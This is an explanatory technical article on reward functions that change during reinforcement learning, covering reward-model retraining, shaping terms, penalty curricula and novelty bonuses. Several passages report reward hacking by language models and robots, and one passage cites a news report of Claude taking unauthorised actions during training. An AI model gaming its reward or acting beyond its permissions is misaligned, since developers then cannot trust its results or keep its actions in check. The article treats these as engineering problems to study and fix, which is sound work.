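# Reward functions that change during reinforcement learning: engineering failures and fixes

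## How reward functions change during training and what a learner keeps from the old one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Most of the theory treats this rule as fixed, but engineers often change it during training by adding a penalty, retraining the network that supplies the scores, or fixing a bug in the grader. A reward function is non-stationary if it gives the same behaviour different scores at different times in training. Such changes cause difficulty because the program's stored data, predictions, settings and learned behaviour all date from the earlier reward function.

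### Policy, reward and value

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the parts of a reinforcement learning problem with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 while the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, generally written as the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Moving the target to 60°F halfway through training would make the reward non-stationary, because the reward at 70°F would drop from 1 to 0.

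Actions can pay off late, so the learner maximises the discounted return, a sum of present and future rewards:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to distant rewards. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onwards when the current policy chooses the actions. Engineers rarely know V exactly, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. Q(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better that action does than the policy's average. V and Q depend on both the reward and the policy, so a change in either makes old estimates wrong.

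Policy-gradient methods, the most common family in language-model training, use the advantage directly. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert explains that each update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes an action more probable by a number for how good the action was. The action becomes more frequent if the number is positive and rarer if it is negative.

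Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes on-policy methods as using only recent data from the current policy. Off-policy methods also reuse older data kept in a replay buffer. On-policy training is usually more stable but needs more interactions with the environment.

### Rewards learned from preferences

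For a language model the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole answer y, which usually gets a single score with no discounting. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so teams train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from human comparisons. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

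P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training picks the reward model that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable, and that probability depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions therefore fit the same comparisons equally well unless someone fixes the score of a reference answer. Two reward models can agree on every ranking but have different zero points. If a team swaps one for the other during a run, every score may jump although no preference has changed.

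The policy then maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With a fixed reward r and a KL penalty of weight β toward a reference policy π_ref, the best policy gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). If a new reward changes an answer's score by Δ, the answer's probability under the best policy is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(Δ/β). The best policy for a prompt therefore stays the same if every answer's score changes by the same amount, but it shifts if only some scores change, and a small β magnifies the shift.

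Two algorithms do most of this work in practice. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, updates a critic, and computes an advantage for each token, meaning each word or word fragment. It then adjusts the token probabilities, and it clips the ratio of new to old probability to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other:

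A_j = (r_j − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If every score rises by 3, GRPO's advantages stay the same because the group's mean also rises by 3. PPO's critic has to learn the new level before its advantage estimates are accurate again.

### What "stationary" means, and which guarantees need it

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which an environment is stationary if the joint probability of the next state and the reward, given the current state and action, stays the same over time. An environment can be non-stationary even if its reward function stays fixed, for instance when a robot's motor wears out. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents a changing reward as a function that switches at set times: R₀(s,a) up to time T₀, then R₁(s,a)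 up to T₁, and so on. Each Rᵢ is one version of the reward. In a real training job, a new version begins with any change to the reward model's weights, the grading code, the judge's prompt, the coefficient on any term, or any normalisation statistics.

Averaging shows why the theory needs a fixed reward. A learner can estimate an action's value by averaging all the rewards the action has earned, and this mean converges to the true value if the rewards come from one fixed distribution. But if an action earns 1 a thousand times and the reward then drops to 0, the mean takes another 9,000 samples to fall to 0.1. An estimate that moves a constant tenth of the way towards each new reward loses 99% of the old rewards' influence in 44 samples, but it never settles because each new reward keeps moving it. Convergence proofs for classical value-learning methods such as Q-learning require step sizes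 that shrink towards zero, and these shrinking steps keep a learner near an outdated estimate after the reward changes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention learning rates that do not shrink to zero as one way to cope with changing rewards.

Theorists who allow the reward to change can bound a learner's dynamic regret, which is the reward it misses in each episode relative to an optimal policy. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this using a variation budget, which adds up how much rewards and transitions change from episode to episode. These bounds get looser as the budget grows, and they apply to small, finite problems rather than language models.

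An algorithm can still work after it loses its theoretical guarantee. Kaufmann and colleagues note that RLHF breaks the stationarity assumption whenever it updates the reward model, and that researchers have nonetheless applied conventional algorithms with little or no modification. The theory is therefore a reason to check for problems, but it is little help in predicting how serious they will be in a given run.

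### Why teams change a reward at all

A reward model is trained on a particular set of answers, often written by an early version of the policy. As training continues, the policy starts to write different kinds of answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when a reward model cannot match human judgement everywhere, the best fit to the answers it was trained on differs from the best fit to the later ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift under a misspecified model. According to the paper, even unlimited reward model training data of the old kind and unlimited reinforcement learning may therefore not lead to the best policy.

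Overoptimisation means training past the point where increases in the proxy reward (the score the policy trains on) still improve the gold reward (a more trusted score used as a check). In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions against a fixed rubric, a written list of criteria that a language-model judge applies. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower at step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

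Not every frozen reward becomes unreliable this quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a frozen judge scored 25,600 answers from a small language model over 100 training steps, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The comparison is loose, though, because the medical run only started to go wrong at step 240, and the two experiments used different models and tasks.

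Direct evidence supports updating the reward model during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted a reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO, and the policy's true reward rose faster than that of a policy trained against the original reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also support updating, but they note that a reward model trained online with one policy may not work well for training a new policy from scratch, because the reward model and the first policy become fitted to each other.

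Teams also change rewards simply because they see something they dislike. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty. Without it, the reasoning part of the model's output stayed about the same length while the answer part grew rapidly. The paper attributes this growth to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. An engineer who saw this halfway through a run would have good reason to add a length penalty then.

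### The ways a reward changes

Some reward functions change on a schedule that engineers set before training begins. *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives an example using CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policy received a reward of 1 when the pole's angle was within an interval that moved steadily from (−0.2095, 0.06) radians to (−0.06, 0.2095). A pole leaning ten degrees to the negative side earned the full reward at the start and none at the end.

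Retraining a reward model changes the reward function abruptly. In iterated RLHF, a team collects preferences on the policy's answers, trains a reward model on them, optimises the policy against it and repeats the cycle. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this process. When new preferences arrive continuously, the changes are smaller and more frequent, and the reward function may never stop changing. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from a trainer's comparisons, updates its reward model during training in this way.

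A judge can also train alongside the policy. Zeng and colleagues describe adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's output, while the policy learns to produce output that the network mistakes for demonstrations. As the judge improves, an answer that scored well earlier in training may score badly later. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a related loop in which the current policy generates the data for the next reward model, so the policy's behaviour affects its later reward.

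Running statistics change the reward without anyone editing it. Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement learning library, has a wrapper that rescales rewards so that discounted returns have roughly unit variance (*Reward Wrappers*). The scaling depends on past trajectories, and Gymnasium warns that it is wrong when the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. The length penalty in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on large-scale reinforcement learning for a language model, can also change during training. It compares each successful answer with a reference length computed from the successful answers to the same prompt. If the policy learns to write shorter answers, the reference falls, and an answer of a given length is penalized more than it would have been earlier.

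Finally, the reward function may change because someone fixes or breaks the grader during a run. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a fault at the AI company Anthropic in which 8% of training environments exposed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to the grader. Fixing such a fault during a run would change the reward only in those environments, so the average reward across all environments might barely change.

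### Changes that leave the reward function alone

Engineers can test whether a reward function has changed by scoring a fixed set of prompts and answers with the scorer as it stood before and after the suspected change. If the scores differ by more than the scorer's ordinary noise, the reward function has a new version. A moving reward curve does not prove this.

Average reward can change while the reward function stays the same, because the policy or the mix of tasks may have changed. As a policy learns, it gets more reward and its value function rises, so the critic has a moving target even when the reward function is fixed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported a change in the mix of tasks. After its language model Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on pre-release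 models for several weeks. Removing environments changes what a model practises and its average reward, even if the remaining tasks score answers exactly as before.

A third possibility is that the reward was faulty from the start. *R$^2$PO* (2026) describes a training reward that checked only whether certain formatting tags were present, whereas the evaluation script required each tag to appear exactly once. The fault showed only late in the run, when the model learned to produce redundant tags, which the training reward did not penalize but which failed the evaluation. The reward stayed the same throughout. Tightening the check at that point would have changed the reward, with the consequences described below.

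### What outlasts the change

Suppose a team trains a language model on mathematics questions for 1,000 steps. For the first 500, the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers have become very long, so from step 501 the grader also subtracts 0.5 from any answer over 2,000 tokens. With made-up but plausible numbers, the policy at the moment of the switch looks like this:

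| Answers | Share of output | Correct | Average reward, old grader | Average reward, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Short | 10% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All | 100% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.34 |

When a reward function that favored long answers is changed to favor short ones, four things can slow the learner's adjustment: stored reward labels, old value estimates, settings tuned to the old reward scale, and the policy's learned tendency to write long answers.

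Old reward labels affect off-policy learners because they train on stored experience. A correct long answer from step 300 is stored in the replay buffer with a reward of 1, though the present grader would give it 0.5. As long as more than 80% of the buffer's long answers carry old labels, their average reward stays above 0.70, and the data still favour long answers. *PEBBLE* addresses this by relabelling (rescoring) all past experience whenever the reward model changes. PPO and GRPO mostly avoid the problem because they train on fresh samples.

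In PPO, the critic's estimates lag behind a change in the reward. The critic still predicts 0.79 for a typical question, while the policy now earns 0.34. A correct long answer scores 0.5, which is 0.16 above the true average but 0.29 below the critic's estimate, so the update makes a better-than-average answer less likely. If the critic supplied only one estimate per prompt, these errors would cancel over many samples and only add noise. But PPO's advantage estimates usually include the critic's predictions for later tokens, and outdated predictions there can push the policy systematically in the wrong direction. GRPO avoids this lag because it computes a new baseline from each group of answers.

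Settings chosen for the old reward also go out of date, but less visibly. By the formula for the best policy, a length penalty of 0.5 divides the odds of a long answer against a short one by e⁵, about 148, when β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β = 0.5. A team that chose β when only correctness counted has therefore also determined, without meaning to, how strongly the length penalty will affect the policy. Monitoring rules can fail too, such as a script that keeps the checkpoint with the highest average reward. A policy that switched entirely to short answers would earn 0.70, less than the 0.79 earned at step 500, so the script would return the old model unless short answers became much more accurate.

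The policy's habits remain even if the team rescores the buffer, retrains the critic and retunes every setting. A length penalty works by comparing long answers with short ones, so the policy has to write some short answers. If it wrote long answers 90% of the time, 43% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain only long answers (0.9⁸), and at 99% the share would be 92%. Every answer in these groups receives the same penalty, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the same advantages as under the old grader.

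Groups without a useful contrast are common in real runs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of groups had eight right answers or eight wrong ones and gave almost no signal. *DLER* (2025) trained with a length limit and found that early on, all 16 answers scored zero for around half the prompts, some of them because they ran over the limit. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of habit separately. It applied the same length-penalised reward to an early and a late checkpoint from one pretraining run. The late checkpoint became both accurate and brief. The early one failed to train, which the paper attributes to its not yet having learned to solve the problems at medium length. Without the penalty, the early checkpoint learned to write almost nothing but long answers. Because the experiment varied the starting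 model and kept the reward fixed, it is only an analogy for changing the reward during training. Habits can also change quickly. In *DLER*, the policy cut its token use sharply in the early stages, then lengthened its answers again until they filled the budget.

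## Scheduled shaping terms, reward curricula and exploration bonuses

Engineers plan some reward changes before training begins. They may add shaping terms that guide the policy early on and then fade out, delay a penalty until the policy can do the task, or give a bonus for visiting states the policy has rarely seen. Shaping terms should speed up learning without changing the best policy, and there is a proof that terms of one particular form leave it unchanged. A penalty for jerky movement or long answers is meant to change the best policy, so no such proof can apply to it, and the evidence for introducing it late is experimental.

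### Why a fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding a guiding term to the task reward. A careless term can teach the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal, but it rode in loops, collecting the shaping reward on every lap.

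In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a shaping term of the following form cannot do this:

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s' is the state after it, and Φ is the potential, a number for how promising a state looks. A robot's potential might rise as it gets closer to its goal. Over three steps the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

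The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. Over T steps, only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The action values become Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), which shifts every action's value in a state equally and preserves their ranking. The cyclist would gain nothing from riding in a loop, because the penalty for riding away from the goal would cancel the reward for riding towards it.

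*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* cites a proof that, for learners that keep a separate value for each state, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ. A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess that the learner corrects with experience.

The proof needs the discount factor in F and a potential of zero at the end of the episode, but practitioners sometimes omit one or the other. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) rewards a mobile robot for progress along a path and describes this term as potential-based. However, the term is a plain difference, Φ(s') − Φ(s), while the robot trains with γ = 0.99. The potentials therefore don't cancel completely, and the robot receives a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s), or 1% of the potential, for each state along the way. This slightly favours lingering in states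 with high potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) claims no guarantee for its rewards written by a language model, because they lack the discount correction and include penalties for stagnation. It also warns that a bonus at every step can make a longer episode more rewarding than finishing the task.

### A potential that changes during an episode

Suppose the potential itself changes, and write Φ_t for its form at time t. Code that computes the shaping reward from whatever potential is current will evaluate both terms with Φ_t:

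F_t = γΦ_t(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t)

On the next step the code subtracts the potential of s_(t+1) again, but by then it uses Φ_(t+1). The two entries for that state no longer cancel, and they leave a residual of

γ^(t+1)·[Φ_t(s_(t+1)) − Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1))]

When γ = 1 and the potential is a weight times some feature of the state, such as the number of parts a robot has assembled, raising the weight in mid-episode can create an unintended penalty. If a schedule raises the weight from 1 to 2 when the feature's value is 3, the robot has received 1 × 3 = 3 for reaching the state but loses 2 × 3 = 6 on leaving it, a net penalty of 3. The penalty grows with the feature's value, so it is largest where the robot has made the most of the progress that the higher weight was supposed to encourage.

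Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko removed the residual in 2012. In their dynamic form, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, restate it, each potential belongs to the moment at which the agent arrives in the state:

F = γΦ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t)

A made-up episode illustrates the difference. The feature goes from 0 to 3 to 5, and the weight rises from 1 to 2 during the first step. The episode then ends in a state with zero potential.

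| Step | Feature value | Both terms use the potential of time t | Dynamic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 1×3 − 1×0 = 3 | 2×3 − 1×0 = 6 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 2×5 − 2×3 = 4 | 2×5 − 2×3 = 4 |
| 3 | 5 to end | 0 − 2×5 = −10 | 0 − 2×5 = −10 |
| Total | | −3 | 0 |

The starting potential is 0, so the correct total is 0. The fix is to store the potential credited on arrival and subtract that same number on departure, instead of recomputing it.

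Changing the shaping term only between episodes leaves no residual within an episode, because every step uses the same potential. This is often the simplest remedy, but large training jobs run thousands of simulated environments whose episodes end at different times. If they all read one global weight, a change will occur in the middle of most episodes. Each environment therefore has to keep its own copy of the weight and update it only when it resets.

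*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a potential throughout training. The paper states that the guarantee holds however the potential changes over time. This is true if the shaping term uses the dynamic form or if the potential changes only between episodes, but not if the potential changes within an episode and both terms use the potential of time t. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that the guarantee also does not extend to other bonuses that vary with time.

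The proof also concerns only which policy is best, and a learner may still have trouble finding that policy. When the potential changes, the correct value of every state shifts by the difference between the old and new potentials, and the critic has to relearn it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of adaptive reward methods and finds that the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability is unresolved.

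### The flaw in learned advice

Good potentials are hard to write because they must put a number on every state. People find it easier to give advice such as "moving right is good here". In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any such advice into a potential. The learner trains a second value function Φ(s,a) on the advice with its sign reversed, while also learning the task. Differences in Φ then supply the shaping reward in the dynamic form. The original paper claimed that the best policy would not change as long as Φ started at zero.

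Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this claim is false. Future shaping rewards from time t sum to −Φ_t(s,a), which uses the current potential rather than the initial one. Starting Φ at zero therefore corrects the values only at the first step. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the bias differs between actions and can reverse their ranking.

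The test used a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and bad advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. In a cell next to the goal, stepping forward is worth 1. Stepping back and then returning takes three moves and is worth 0.3² = 0.09. If the potential of stepping back has reached −1, its shaped value is 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so a learner that picks the highest value will step back. Across 50 runs, the original method failed to settle on the best policy, and raising the initial exploration rate to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. The earlier paper had tested only good advice, which hid the problem.

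Adding Φ_t back when choosing an action restores the correct policy but removes the benefit of the advice. With good advice, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that Φ keeps becoming more negative for good actions, so the latest value, which the correction adds, outweighs the older values that went into the shaping reward. The correction therefore discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

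Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The learner estimates the task's values from the task reward only, and advice influences its choice of actions with a weight that falls to zero over a set number of episodes. This learner found the best policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than an unaided learner on a 20×20 grid and a pole-balancing task. The comparison slightly favors this learner because the experimenters tuned the fading time to the quality of the advice, which nobody knows beforehand in practice. On the small grid, they chose 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Even so, keeping temporary advice out of the reward prevents old advice from persisting in the task's value estimates.

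### Penalties that arrive after the task is learned

A reward curriculum starts with a simple reward and moves to the full one, usually because penalties in the full reward discourage exploration. A robot that loses points for moving may learn to stand still before it has earned any reward by moving.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, ran a broad test of this idea. They divided the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, such as penalties for effort or jerky motion:

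r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour

In the first phase, w is 0. It rises to its target value when progress on the task levels off. Progress counts as level when a line fitted to the recent task reward has a slope close to zero and the policy's reward is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. The second condition is there because a flat curve at the start only means that learning has not begun.

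The tests covered 12 simulated control tasks, a mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles, and four tasks for a robot arm. They used two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, with three random seeds each. On the control tasks, the full reward rose from 0.637 with ordinary training to 0.690 with the curriculum. The part of the reward for the task itself rose more, from 0.419 to 0.594, which suggests that agents trained without the curriculum had often earned their reward by moving gently and neglecting the task.

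Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect with PPO in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*. Their simulated household robot had to carry an object to a target and was penalized for displacing other objects. Its success rate after 45 million frames of training was 18.0% when the penalty applied from the start and 80.1% when it applied only for the last 25 million frames.

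| Test | Measure | Full reward from the start | Behaviour penalty added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, 12 control tasks | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Freitag and colleagues, mobile robot | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Freitag and colleagues, robot arm, w = 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Ni and colleagues, household robot | Success | 18.0% | 80.1% |
| Ni and colleagues, household robot | Success without displacing other objects | 10.5% | 46.5% |

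Ni and colleagues also examined how the early penalty lowered success. Of 20 runs that had the penalty from the start, 16 ended with success rates below 10%. The robots in those runs picked up the object in 94.1% of episodes, which earned a bonus, and then ended the episode within about seven steps, before they could knock anything over. A robot that never received the penalty succeeded 82.7% of the time, but only 35.5% of its episodes were both successful and free of disturbance. Compared with that robot, delaying the penalty raised clean successes by 11 percentage points and lowered overall success by under 3 points.

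This penalty is related to shaping. At each step, it is proportional to the change in the other objects' distance from their original places. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final displacement, just as potentials cancel to leave the last one. A shaping term would need a final potential of zero to have no effect on the best policy. Ni and colleagues keep the final term because they want to penalise the final displacement. A robot can therefore move a chair out of the way and put it back with no net penalty, and their robots did learn to displace objects temporarily in about 5% of episodes.

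The exact timing of the switch seems to matter less than making the first phase long enough. Freitag and colleagues compared their rule with two threshold rules and with fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps. Only the switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and it still beat training on the full reward throughout. With both threshold rules, the policy never reached the threshold on a swimming task, so the penalty never took effect.

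The speed of the transition also didn't matter much. An instant change gave similar results to linear or cosine ramps over 50,000 to 200,000 steps, with a slight tendency for longer ramps to do better. Freitag and colleagues had expected abrupt changes to disrupt the value estimates. They suggest that the effect was mild because the old reward is part of the new one, so the policy is still rewarded for much of what it has learned. They did not test a switch to an unrelated or opposed reward, which might be more disruptive.

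### What carries over from the first phase

The replay buffer in the 2026 robotics study stores the two parts of the reward separately and combines them with the current w whenever the learner draws a sample, so old experience always has an up-to-date reward. In the paper's ablation, on two tasks with two seeds each, emptying the buffer at the switch made the reward more variable but left final performance similar. This supports a weaker claim than the abstract's, which is that reusing old experience is "critical for training stability". The test was also mild, because w rose slowly and the emptied buffer quickly filled with new samples collected at low w.

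The 2024 predecessor ran a similar comparison with an instant switch, three tasks and four seeds. Emptying the buffer again made little difference. Resetting the networks' weights substantially reduced performance, whereas in the 2026 study the reset networks recovered after a short unstable period. Together, the two ablations suggest that the main benefit comes from the skill learned in the first phase, not from the stored data. Ni and colleagues' result also suggests this, since PPO keeps no replay buffer. However, networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, so keeping the old weights can be a disadvantage.

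The 2024 paper by Freitag and colleagues reports that in some environments, a policy that succeeded in the first phase got worse after the switch to the second. It leaves making the switch more stable to future work. The curriculum still hurt performance in some of the 2026 results. With TD3 on the swimming task, the average full reward was 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the curriculum, which also varied far more between seeds. On a task of turning an object with a finger, the curriculum did worse with both algorithms. When the behaviour weight reached 0.75, all methods ended near 0% success on the robot-arm tasks, so a penalty can be too large even when it is introduced late. Freitag and colleagues also cite a three-stage curriculum for autonomous trucks, by Deepthi Pathare and colleagues, that was largely ineffective.

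One failure occurred because the factor (1 − w) shrinks the task reward as w rises. In an early version for the mobile robot, the task reward included the reward of 10 for reaching the goal, so raising w to its target of 0.5 halved that reward. With SAC, the policy then earned more by driving smoothly without ever reaching the goal. The researchers took the goal reward out of the schedule and kept it at 10 throughout. Teams that gradually increase one reward term should check whether their formula also reduces another.

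Some curricula can avoid a conflict between phases. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with a reward only at the goal and later add a potential based on distance to the goal. The potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the policy has nothing to unlearn. In robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, they report higher success rates and more efficient learning than with either reward alone or with the reverse order. This works only for rewards that guide learning, because a penalty meant to change behaviour cannot be written as a potential.

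### A stacking robot that lost its first skill

Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO to stack three cubes. They gated the reward so that only the first cube counted at first, and the next cube began to count once the robot succeeded 90% of the time. In the first version, the robot's observations contained zeros in place of the positions of cubes that did not yet count. The robot learned to place the first cube but could no longer do so when the second cube began to count.

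The reward and the robot's observations had both changed at that moment. The paper attributes the loss to the observations, because inputs that had always been zero suddenly became nonzero and disturbed both the policy and the critic. Further versions make it possible to check this explanation.

| Positions of inactive cubes | Stacking order | Episode ends when | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with zeros | Fixed | Active cubes are in place | 0% |
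| Visible | Fixed | Active cubes are in place | 0% |
| Visible | Fixed | All three cubes are in place | 81% |
| Visible | Random in each episode | Active cubes are in place | 90% |

All four versions used the gated reward and two of them succeeded, so gating alone does not destroy the skill. Making every cube visible from the start removed the sudden change in observations, but accuracy stayed at 0%, so that change cannot be the whole explanation either.

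The successful versions suggest that the fixed order failed because the robot could complete the first stage without learning anything about the other two cubes, and the episode ended before it had any reason to touch them. With a random order, each cube came first in some episodes, so the network learned to use all the positions before the reward expanded. Letting episodes continue until all three cubes were in place also helped, perhaps because the robot then spent time among the other cubes. Anca and colleagues report a single accuracy for each version, so the gap between 81% and 90% may not mean much, but the gap between 0% and either figure is hard to attribute to chance.

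### Late penalties and late preference rewards in language models

Language-model developers also add some reward terms only later in training. The 2025 Kimi k1.5 technical report describes a length reward that compares answers to the same prompt. A correct answer gets 0.5 if it is the shortest and −0.5 if it is the longest, with values in between scaled linearly by length. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. Preliminary experiments indicated that this term could slow early training, so the Kimi team first trained without it and then applied it at constant strength.

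The reason is that a model needs room to explore before it can solve the problems, much as in robotics. The closest experimental support is the length-penalised reward in the previous section that worked only for the later of two checkpoints. Kimi's formula also still separates the longest answer from the shortest when every answer in a group is long, whereas a penalty for exceeding a fixed length would apply equally to all of them and cancel out.

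DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 gives a different reason for delaying a reward. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and a reward model trained on human preferences contributed only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that longer training against this reward model could lead to reward hacking. The short phase limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors without correcting them.

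These accounts of what two laboratories did are weaker evidence than the robotics comparisons. DeepSeek introduced general instruction data at the same time as the preference reward, so the reward was not the only change. The safe number of steps depends on the batch size, the learning rate, the KL penalty and the quality of the reward model, so other teams can't copy the 400-step limit.

### Why novelty bonuses never stay still

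If a task gives a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, a learner may never receive any. A common remedy is to add a bonus for novelty. A count-based bonus equals β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus shrinks as the policy revisits states, so the reward function changes throughout training.

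Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that large early bonuses persist in the learner's Q-values after the bonuses themselves have shrunk. The learner may then keep returning to states that used to give large bonuses, or oscillate between neighbouring states. Lowering β does not fix this at once, because it affects only future rewards, not the bonuses already in the estimates.

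One remedy is to keep two value functions, Q for the task and U for the bonus, and to choose actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero stops exploration immediately, and Q never includes the bonus. On a set of control tasks, this method outperformed methods that add the bonus to the reward. But it also uses the uncertainty of its value estimates to direct exploration, so the separation may not account for the whole gain. U also still has to learn from a bonus that keeps shrinking.

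*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) addresses that remaining problem with a method called SOFE. Its example is a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If the policy's input doesn't include whether the step is odd or even, the reward seems to change without reason, and no fixed rule for acting is best. Adding that information makes the reward a fixed function of the input.

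SOFE does the same for novelty by adding the visit counts to the state. The bonus for entering a state depends only on the state and its count, so a learner that sees the counts faces a fixed reward function. The method requires that the current counts and the latest move determine the next counts, which they do because one count rises by 1 and the rest stay the same. The drawback is a much larger set of states, because the same position in a maze becomes a different state after each new visit. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks handle more states better than a changing reward.

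In maze experiments, agents given the visit counts generally covered more ground than agents that earned the same bonus but were not given the counts. In a maze whose goal was 75 coordinated moves away, three PPO and actor-critic learners came close to the best possible result only with SOFE. The counts helped even the learner with a memory, which could in principle have learned to keep count itself. For image-based tasks, SOFE replaced the counts with a compact summary of the places visited. With this summary, a leading exploration method consistently reached the goals in a maze game where it had not done so before.

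SOFE's results are less uniform on DeepSea, a test in which the goal gets harder to find as the grid grows. Its advantage over DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, evidently depends on the algorithm it is used with. With the value-learning algorithm DQN, SOFE scored 0.42 on the largest grid against DeRL's 0.10, but 0.78 against 0.95 on the second-smallest. With PPO, it scored 0.07 against DeRL's 0.63 on the second-largest grid. The spread between evaluations was often around 0.3, so the smaller differences may be noise.

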